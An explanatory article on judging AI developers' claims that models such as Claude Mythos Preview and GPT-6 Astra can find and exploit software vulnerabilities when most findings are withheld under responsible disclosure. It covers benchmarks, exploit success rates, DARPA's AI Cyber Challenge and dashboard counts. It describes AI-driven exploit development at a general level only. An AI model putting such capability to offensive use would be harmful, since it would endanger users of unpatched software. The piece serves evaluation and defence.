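# Judging claims about AI hacking ability when the findings are withheld under responsible disclosure

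## Cyber capability claims and why their evidence is withheld

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) report that their models can find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks against them. Governments considering whether to restrict such models and software firms deciding how fast to patch have reason to check these reports. Checking is hard because security researchers customarily keep a flaw secret until the software's maintainers have fixed it. An AI developer that follows this custom cannot show most of its evidence when it makes its claim.

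The best documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but described only a handful of them.

### Flaws, exploits and private reports

A bug is any mistake in a program. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security guarantee, such as the guarantee that one user of a machine cannot read another's files. A bug that breaks no such guarantee can still become a vulnerability later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes an example in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service relies on. The bug dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it.

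An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to get the attacker something, such as full control of the machine. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee that an exploit can be written for it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps apart cloud customers who share a computer, but could not produce a working exploit. It also found remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel and had exploited none of them after several thousand scans, although it did write exploits that give an ordinary local user administrator privileges. A proof of concept is an input or program that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, often by crashing the software, and can do much less than an exploit.

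Reviewers rate a vulnerability's severity as low, medium, high or critical, according to its impact. The flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail vary considerably in severity. One in FFmpeg lets a malicious video write a few stray bytes of memory, and they doubt that an attacker could do much with it beyond causing a crash. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets a remote attacker crash a machine repeatedly. A 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, lets a stranger on the internet take complete control of a file server. The FreeBSD flaw has the public identifier CVE-2026-4747. The CVE programme issues these identifiers, and GitHub, the code-hosting company, issues its own (GHSA) through its advisory database. Identifiers at least let outsiders be sure they are discussing the same flaw as everyone else.

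A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds it. An N-day is already public, usually with a patch, but remains on systems whose owners have not updated them. The difference matters for judging a model because an N-day may appear in its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some old Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. No published answer exists for a zero-day, so they treat the discovery of one as genuine. But a careful finder has to keep zero-days secret, so outsiders cannot see the findings that are least likely to have been copied. Carlini and colleagues published exploits for two N-days as stand-ins for the zero-day exploits they could not show.

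Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, is the procedure that keeps the evidence private. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, who confirms it, writes a patch and releases it. The finder publishes the details once the patch is out or a deadline has passed. The disclosure window is the time between the private report and publication.

Anthropic checks findings in several steps before reporting them to maintainers. One copy of the model writes a report with a proof of concept, and another reviews it to confirm that the flaw is "real and interesting", which weeds out technically valid but trivial bugs. Anthropic then sorts the remaining reports, and hired security professionals check the most severe ones. Carlini and colleagues promise to publish the findings mentioned in their post no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting them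 to the maintainer. Because this deadline runs from the report rather than the discovery, a finding still awaiting human review has no publication deadline.

### Right and wrong alarms

A crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces is a candidate finding until someone checks it. It becomes a confirmed finding when a reviewer judges it real. How reliable that confirmation is depends heavily on whether the reviewer was another copy of the model, a paid contractor or the maintainer.

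| | The code has a vulnerability | The code is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The system reports one** | True positive | False positive (a false alarm) |
| **The system reports nothing** | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the system reports. The false positive rate is the share of sound code that the system wrongly flags. Journalists often use "false positive rate" to mean instead the share of reports that are wrong, which is one minus precision.

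A system can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have low precision. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 100 contain a vulnerability, and a system flags 90 of those along with 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. But it has raised 495 false alarms alongside its 90 real findings, so its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is only about 15%. Because real flaws are rare in mature code, even a system that seldom errs on any one function can have low precision.

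Nobody can compute recall, the share of existing vulnerabilities a system finds, for Linux or a web browser, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in them. An evaluator can measure recall only on code whose flaws are already known, and there the system may be copying known answers.

A count of reports means little without their precision, the share that are correct. In *Flaw And Order*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Kosman (2025) gave the results of running CodeQL, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, on four well-known projects. It flagged 929 issues in the file-transfer tool curl, 6,409 in the database Redis, 36,361 in the Linux kernel and 46,589 in FFmpeg, for a total of 90,288. Kosman calculated that a person spending three minutes on each would need about 4,514 hours to review them. Until they are reviewed, these are only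 warnings and should not be counted as discovered vulnerabilities. Too many false alarms can also cause real problems to be missed. *ZeroFalse* (2025), a paper on using language models to filter such output, describes the "alert fatigue" that leads developers to stop trusting the tool and ignore even its valid warnings.

### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview together with a programme for using it defensively, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would get the model for defensive work. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to make the model generally available.

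Anthropic states its headline claim in two ways on the same page. The introduction describes thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Further down, the page describes thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and browser, along with other important software. The first version claims only some vulnerabilities in each operating system and browser, but a hasty reader of the second could think there were thousands in operating systems and browsers alone.

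Carlini and colleagues report thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities beyond the ones they describe, and say that over 99% of what the model had found was still unpatched. Elsewhere in the same post, they say that fewer than 1% of the "potential vulnerabilities" had been patched, a term that can include candidates no human had yet confirmed. On either wording, an outsider could hope to inspect fewer than ten of every thousand findings.

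They withhold details of the rest because publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed would be irresponsible. This is a good reason, and it applies to any finder, modest or boastful. An attacker who learns of an unpatched flaw can use it on every machine that runs the software. Even releasing a patch is dangerous for a while, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was and many systems run for months without it.

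The decision to withhold the model itself rests on a separate argument. Carlini and colleagues expect tools of this kind to favour defenders in the long run, and they cite fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs and watch for crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers have since become a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could still gain an advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly, so they want the maintainers of critical software to have a head start. They also want time to build safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

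Withholding both the model and the findings made the claims harder to verify than withholding either alone would have. Outsiders could have used the model to search the same software themselves, or used the findings to test the reports one by one, but in April most of them had neither. Carlini and colleagues concede that their silence makes some of the claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes, short fingerprints of the secret documents that anyone can use to check those documents later.

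Access has since widened. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its safeguards are meant to stop everyday users from hacking with it, and they also stop most of them from repeating the April search. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of fuller access to security professionals who apply and qualify, though the models it named were later ones. The backlog of secret findings has also grown. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that checking and patching them had become slower than finding them.

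### What the critics found missing

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was among the first to object. On 8 April NBC News reported her view that the technical post left out many details needed to verify it, according to the institute's list of press coverage. Four days later, in Observer remarks that the institute reprinted as *‘Safety first’ puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she said Anthropic had given no false positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that the refusal to release the model, even in a limited way for independent evaluation, served the company's image while keeping experts from validating the claims.

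Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, were kinder about Anthropic's motives but asked for much the same numbers. They wrote that the public had seen a "highlight reel", and they most wanted the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. The false alarm rate changes at every stage of Anthropic's procedure, as the second copy of the model and then the contractors throw out bad reports. Nearly all the reports that reach a maintainer might be real even if most of the original candidates were false, in which case skilled people would still be doing a large part of the work. Anthropic's one published check of this kind covers 198 reports and measures how well contractors agreed with the model about severity. Schneier and Lie called the result impressive but incomplete.

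Khlaaf's complaint about false positives needs a small correction, because Carlini and colleagues report that they had not yet met a single one in FFmpeg. They credit AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects forbidden memory accesses while a program runs. If AddressSanitizer catches an error on an input the model submits, the error is real, even if the model is wrong about the rest of the code. This is strong evidence for memory errors and answers part of the worry about invented bugs, but it does not establish how severe a flaw is or whether an attacker could reach it in ordinary use. It also does not help with logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because the program does nothing a tool could recognise as forbidden. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check for logic flaws, and they publish no false positive rate for those findings.

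Anthropic argues that older tools could not find the flaws, because the flaws had survived decades of human review and years of automated testing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a flaw can also survive for years if no tool has tested the code that contains it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* discusses 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library that had been continuously fuzzed for seven years. The fuzzing had reached only about 19% of its code, and GStreamer had two active fuzzers, compared with 139 for the cryptography library OpenSSL.

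The FFmpeg example is more convincing. Anthropic reports that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, so it was not missed through neglect. Details given by Carlini and colleagues suggest that the tools missed it because the error occurs only when one video frame contains 65,536 separate slices. Real video uses a handful, and random inputs will hardly ever produce such a frame, but a reader of the code can notice the problem without one. This is decent evidence that the model can catch a kind of flaw that fuzzers miss. It does not show which flaws fuzzers catch that the model misses, or what either would find for the same money.

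Other critics object to gaps in the published evidence. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a security blog, complains that the 244-page system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, contains no count of zero-days. The post also lists what a security reader would expect with such a claim: CVE numbers, a breakdown by severity, a disclosure timeline, a table of findings vendors had confirmed as new, and a false positive rate. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* grants that secrecy about unpatched bugs makes some sense, but objects that it leaves readers unable to judge how much the findings matter.

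Responsible disclosure justifies only some of these gaps. A full table of findings by vendor could show attackers where to look, but a false alarm rate, a severity breakdown of the whole collection, or a comparison with a fuzzer on already patched software would not. Anthropic's experts could estimate the false alarm rate from a small random sample of the raw candidates, which would limit the extra work if they already had a queue.

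Some observers accepted Anthropic's claims without those numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *Claude Mythos* that he was taking the company's word. It had publicly demonstrated many bugs and was working with the largest technology and security firms, and he thought a false claim would quickly backfire. This argument has some force, because partners with their own engineers would soon notice if a tool found nothing. But it is much weaker support for claims about how well the model works. A partner with free credits has reason to keep using a model that finds some real flaws, even if it also raises many false alarms or does only a little better than last year's tools.

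### Four claims in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four claims as one: that the model can find serious flaws, that it finds them in large numbers, that it does so without human help, and that it does so better than other tools. Each could be true while the next is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that the model can find serious flaws is an existence claim, so a few good examples prove it. The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD flaws are public and have patches, and they prove the claim however high the model's false alarm rate is. It is also the least novel of the four claims. Cal Newport pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with more than 500 zero-days.

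Examples cannot support the claim about quantity, which needs a count of distinct findings, the precision of the process that produced them, some account of how the company chose what to show, and a record of the failures. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Results also depend on the choice of targets. Schneier and Lie expect the model to do best on famous open-source projects, which resemble its training data, and worst on software such as medical device firmware or regional banking systems. A high yield in browsers would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would perform on a hospital's devices.

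A claim that a model worked independently needs a record of what people did, because a finished exploit does not show how much they contributed. Anthropic says that the model found nearly all the vulnerabilities described in its technical post "without any human steering". Carlini and colleagues make the narrower claim that no human intervened after the first prompt. People had still chosen the software and built the scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model its tools and divides up the work. For some browser exploits, Carlini and colleagues report that the model produced the basic attack by itself and that they then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

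Superiority to other tools is the hardest of the four to establish, because the other tool, whether a fuzzer, a static analyser, a cheaper model or a human team, has to search the same code with a comparable budget, and somebody has to count what each side missed. Benchmarks offer a ready-made comparison, but only for the ability they measure. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the argument that the alarm was excessive because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos on most cyber tests. The post accepts the scores but disputes the conclusion, since those tests measure general hacking, such as breaking into networks, while Anthropic's claim to novelty concerns discovering and exploiting zero-days. Models with equal scores on general hacking tests can still differ widely in that ability.

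## Benchmark scores and exploit success rates

A cyber benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks with a rule for deciding whether a model has solved each one. In a typical task, the model receives a program with a known vulnerability and must produce an input that triggers it, or an exploit that retrieves a secret string called a flag. The score is usually the share of tasks solved. Maintainers have normally patched the flaws already, so a developer can publish its scores without putting anyone at risk, and anyone with access to the model can in principle rerun the test. But a single percentage leaves out most of the conditions under which the model was tested.

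### What a score leaves out

The number of attempts can change a score substantially. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time. If it gets five independent attempts and one success is enough, its chance of solving the task is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Evaluators call the first figure pass@1 and the second pass@5. Pass@5 is a fair measure of the danger from an attacker, who can try every exploit and keep the one that works. A maintainer who has to read all five reports will care more about pass@1.

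A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on test conditions. Anthropic wrote that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was "close to solving all tasks in CyberGym", a benchmark of known flaws in open-source software. But *Section 3*, an unofficial transcription of the charts in the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.5 a CyberGym score of only 0.51. The system card's tests allowed one try per task at default effort, and the first claim was probably based on more generous conditions.

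A score also depends on the scaffold, meaning the tools around the model. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on its own scaffold and took its competitors' scores from their published materials, according to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026). Some of the lead in such a comparison may come from a better scaffold.

Graders make mistakes too. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic warns that its scores on one benchmark may not match older ones, because it found the grader marking successful answers as wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser script engines, could not reliably detect whether a submission had triggered the intended flaw. OpenAI therefore added a second AI agent to audit each solution. This may well be an improvement, but it means OpenAI's new scores can't be compared with scores from the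 public grader.

Most of these benchmarks also do not penalize wrong answers. Every task contains a flaw, so they never test whether a model raises false alarms about sound code. A model that reports vulnerabilities in every sound program it reads could still score 100%. These scores therefore cannot provide the false alarm rate that Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie asked for.

### Firefox and OSS-Fuzz

Anthropic's most striking success rate comes from a test on the browser Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had found several crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs scripts in web pages, and Mozilla fixed the underlying flaws in Firefox 148. Anthropic then gave the crashes to its models and asked for exploits that copy a secret file, which an ordinary script cannot do. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus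 4.6 had produced two exploits in "several hundred" attempts.

The system card gives the missing denominator of 250 attempts. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and allowed five attempts at each. Mythos Preview therefore wrote a full exploit in 72% of its attempts and achieved at least partial control in 84%. *Firefox 147*, another unofficial transcription of the charts, gives Opus 4.6 rates of 0.8% and 15.2%. Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often if only full exploits count, but less than six times as often if partial control also counts.

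Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successful exploits relied on the same two bugs, whichever category of crash the model had started from. The 72% therefore mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview can exploit those two bugs. To its credit, Anthropic published this and repeated the test with the two bugs removed. Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and across both versions of the test it exploited four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The smaller model Sonnet 4.6 did better once the two bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had been wasting its attempts on promising bugs that it could not exploit.

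The target was also easier than a real browser. It imitated the part of Firefox that handles web content, but left out the process sandbox, which is meant to stop an attacker who takes over a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox. The models were also given the crashes at the start, so the test measures how well they write exploits, not how well they find flaws. Neither the post nor the system card gives a time or token limit for the attempts.

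Anthropic's other internal test does involve discovery. It uses roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where test inputs enter a program. It then graded the worst crash the model could produce on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

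| | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | 595 crashes | "a handful" | 10 |
| **Opus 4.6** | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1 | 0 |

Running the model once per entry point is a good design because Anthropic could not pick the best of many tries. Mythos Preview crashed something at about 8.5% of the 7,000 entry points and took full control at one in 700. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less clear, because Mythos Preview produced nearly four times as many crashes if the tier 1 count for Opus 4.6 includes its tier 2 crashes, and a little over twice as many if the counts are separate. Anthropic did not publish the number of distinct flaws, which may be well below the 595 crashes because several entry points can lead to the same faulty code. Nobody knows how many of the entry points had a flaw to find, so the 8.5% does not show what share of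 the flawed ones the model caught. The ten targets it took full control of are the most impressive part of the result because they were fully patched at the time, but Carlini and colleagues do not name them.

Later versions of this test separate finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, a difference that a single "cyber score" would blur. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, SecurityWeek reported that it came close to the more powerful Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities in the OSS-Fuzz test but was well behind at exploiting them.

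The denominator of a success rate can also shrink during an experiment. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and succeeded on more than half of them, which is possibly little more than 20% of the whole list. The researchers published the two exploits they thought best showed the model's abilities. A later Anthropic test on Windows has a simpler fraction. Working from 21 patches to the system's kernel, without source code, Mythos Preview built eight full exploit chains that gave a low-privilege user complete control.

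### Old benchmarks and harder ones

The system card also reports two public benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, of which Anthropic ran 35 because of infrastructure limits. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten trials. Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score (*Section 3*), so Cybench cannot show the gap between the two models that appeared on Firefox. Anthropic considers the benchmark no longer informative enough.

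CyberGym still left room for improvement. Each of its 1,507 tasks asks the model to reproduce a known flaw from a general description. With one try per task, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Hunting for zero-days is different because the researcher gets no such description.

Benchmarks on which models already scored near the maximum contributed to the dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons had this problem. In its view, Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, but the gap became visible only when researchers released harder tests.

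*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 22 May 2026) reports how Anthropic's model performed on two of these tests and on an updated test of the company's own. The first, ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). A program checks each step, and for the higher steps it reruns the exploit under several random memory layouts so that an exploit relying on a memorised address will fail.

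Every model had 300 turns per attempt and three attempts in each of two variants, one of which prompted the model to use its budget sensibly. Across both variants, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so on any flaw with the same scaffold. One other model on the public scoreboard had managed it on two flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran its own models, but it gave all the transcripts to the outsiders who designed the benchmark, and they verified the results. This makes the result more trustworthy than the Firefox figure.

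ExploitGym, the second test, covers 898 patched flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With two hours per task and the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. Opus 4.6 captured it in 36 and used the intended flaw in 15. The higher count is more relevant to the threat from attackers, who can use any flaw that works. The lower count is the better measure of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, though another model decides which exploits count as intended and may misjudge some of them.

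The third test, SCONE-bench, measures theft from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. In simulation, with eight tries each, Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Mythos Preview being the only model to break every contract. A dollar total is a poor guide to how often a model succeeds, because it can depend on one or two contracts that hold a lot of money. However, Anthropic has released SCONE-bench's tasks and scaffold, so anyone can now test other models on them.

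### Memory and skill

Harder benchmarks leave room for scores to rise, but a model may still recall published answers. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit the flaw. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, used it to sketch an attack, and gained code execution. OpenAI itself reports this and warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's score.

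By contrast, Mythos Preview's work on the same CVE-2023-6702 is good evidence that the model did more than copy. The public exploits for this flaw succeed only by luck, but Mythos Preview wrote one that works almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with someone who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique. This evidence comes from an expert who read the attempt closely, and the score alone would not have provided it.

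Carlini and colleagues had already turned to zero-days because the existing benchmarks were saturated and models might have remembered the answers. This change makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Someone who distrusts a benchmark score can obtain the tasks, run another model on them and look for faults in the grader, but can do none of this with an undisclosed zero-day. Access to the model helps only a little. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access and ran its own hacking tests, but these did not involve Anthropic's undisclosed findings.

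Evaluators can test a model on flaws that became public after its training data ends. The model cannot have memorised these flaws, and once they are patched, the evaluator can publish the whole test. All 12 SCONE-bench contracts have flaws of this kind. OpenAI built a similar set for Astra from V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Such a test becomes outdated as soon as the next model trains on newer data, so somebody has to keep rebuilding it.

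### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, used another solution in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted new flaws in real open-source programs, so the competing systems could not have seen the flaws before, and the organisers could count how many the systems missed.

The contest also penalized errors. Its scoring rewarded teams for proving that a vulnerability existed and for patching it correctly, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the firm that came second. It also rewarded speed and accuracy, and the rules prohibited human interaction. A team would therefore lose points by submitting every suspicion or by waiting until it was certain. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes how the seven finalists differed in how much risk they took and how aggressively they submitted.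 A maintainer would want an AI system to face this trade-off, but none of the Anthropic tests above includes it.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

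The seven systems found the 54 flaws between them, so the 86% is their combined recall, and any one system may have found far fewer. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made the share 77%, and reduced the number to 63 after a review. The corrected article still wrongly says that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 68% of all 63, which is 80% of those they identified. These errors came to light because DARPA published the counts along with the percentages.

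The planted flaws were invented for a contest and, unlike the FFmpeg flaw, had not survived years of review and fuzzing. A system that finds 86% of them might therefore find far fewer natural ones. The 18 real flaws found show that the skill carries over to some extent, but nobody knows how many real flaws there were to find. The scoreboard also rates whole systems, in which the language model is only one component. *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest, examines what drove the results.

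Outsiders can at least look inside these systems. DARPA (2024) scored the semifinal with a public algorithm and required teams to release their systems in order to compete in the final and accept prizes. Four of the seven systems were available on the day of the results. Anyone can run them on new software and count the false alarms, which outsiders can't do with a model its developer hasn't released.

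### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI has gone beyond publishing scores and declared that a model has crossed a defined threshold. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened means protected by the defences that a careful owner would switch on. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

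On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Most of the detail came in the system card two days later.

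The most prominent number is a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and awarded full credit if any attempt reached arbitrary code execution. A score of 100% is therefore compatible with as few as 41 successes in 205 attempts, or 20%, though Astra may have done much better. Anthropic reported a count of 21 flaws in May, but OpenAI used its own infrastructure and a different measure, so the two results are not directly comparable.

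Because of the contamination, the internal set of 20 recent V8 flaws is more informative. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored 11.5%. Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% suggests that the public benchmark overstated its ability, though newer flaws may also be harder and the two figures may not use the same measure. Astra also found two zero-days during this test and used them in its attacks. On Sandbox Bench, a new internal test built almost entirely on zero-days, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. The details of those flaws are secret until maintainers patch them.

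Benchmark scores can't show whether a model breaks "many" hardened systems. The evidence that best matches that claim comes from long trials in which OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack real products without giving it any ideas. Astra had web access, up to 64 subordinate agents and the source code of its targets. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and after another 12 hours it succeeded, including getting past the sandbox. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. OpenAI withholds the product names, configurations and methods.

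An outside test commissioned for the same release is hard to reconcile with this. The security lab Irregular worked with OpenAI to run Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34, with several new zero-days found in the process. But neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty class, Elite, and Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra's attack on a browser's script engine worked with the content sandbox disabled, much like Anthropic's Firefox exploits.

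The two accounts can both be true. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, and it may have allowed less time or fewer agents, or defined "fully hardened" more strictly. Its difficulty classes are also rough, since both models did better on its Hard challenges than on its Medium ones. Still, if Astra had the same 39% success rate on Elite challenges as on Hard ones, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven. The Elite targets therefore do seem to be beyond what Astra could manage under Irregular's conditions.

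OpenAI has given good evidence that Astra can break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. There is much less public evidence that it can break "many" such systems. OpenAI mentions "several" long trials and describes two successes, but doesn't say how many targets Astra failed to breach. The company accepted delays and stricter controls because of the designation, which suggests that it believes its claim, and a cautious developer might reasonably apply the label early. But OpenAI chose to say that Astra meets the threshold, when in August it had said only that it could not rule this out. It could publish how many products Astra attacked and how many it breached without identifying any unpatched flaw.

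## Vulnerability counts and reviewed samples

The reported counts of Mythos Preview's findings were thousands of vulnerabilities in April, more than ten thousand in May, and nearly 38,000 by November. These counts cover different sets of findings, so they are not one growing total. The ten thousand are high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic's partners reported finding in their own software. The 38,000 are candidate findings of every severity in open-source software, and outside firms have reviewed about one in six of them.

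The press soon conflated the two sets of figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* summarised the May announcement as more than 10,000 critical flaws across 1,000 open-source projects, with only 97 of the flaws patched. Those 97 patches were for flaws found in the open-source search, where the model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical.

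Outsiders can do little to assess the partners' figure, because Anthropic published no count of the candidates or reviews behind it. The most detailed example is Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare's team considers its false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's post gives neither rate. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the project's results, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. Bugs that the partners fix quietly in their own products never appear in the public figures.

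### Two routes to the maintainer

Since May, Anthropic (2026) has kept a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software. The table compares three snapshots. The August figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. The figures for rejected findings were calculated by subtraction.

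| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidates** | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside firms** | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed** | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| **Reviewed but rejected** | 174 | 432 | 367 |
| **Confirmed, as a share of reviewed** | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| **Patched** | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The November snapshot was apparently still the latest at the end of the month, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) quoted the snapshot's totals on 30 November.

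The top row, which counts candidates, needs the most careful interpretation. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before any triage. A suspicion about a line of code therefore adds as much to the total as an input that crashes a program. The count also covers all of Anthropic's models. In May the company credited the 23,019 candidates to Mythos Preview, but the November total includes candidates from later models of the same class, so the growth since May is not evidence about Mythos Preview alone.

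The number of projects is also easy to misread. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects to collect its 23,019 candidates, but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that they came from 281. The dashboard's wording at the time, which Coopersmith (2026) copied into *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, gives 281 as the number of projects to which Anthropic had disclosed something. Dividing the candidates by 281 gives about 82 per project, when the true average was below 23.

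The 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers by November reached them by two routes, so the lower rows are not a funnel in which each number is part of the one above it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce a finding, judge whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report. Maintainers had received 1,862 findings this way. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63% of the total, directly without that check, and according to the dashboard these "may contain false positives". About 4,100 findings that the firms had confirmed had not gone out as firm-checked reports. Anthropic attributes much of this backlog to limited capacity.

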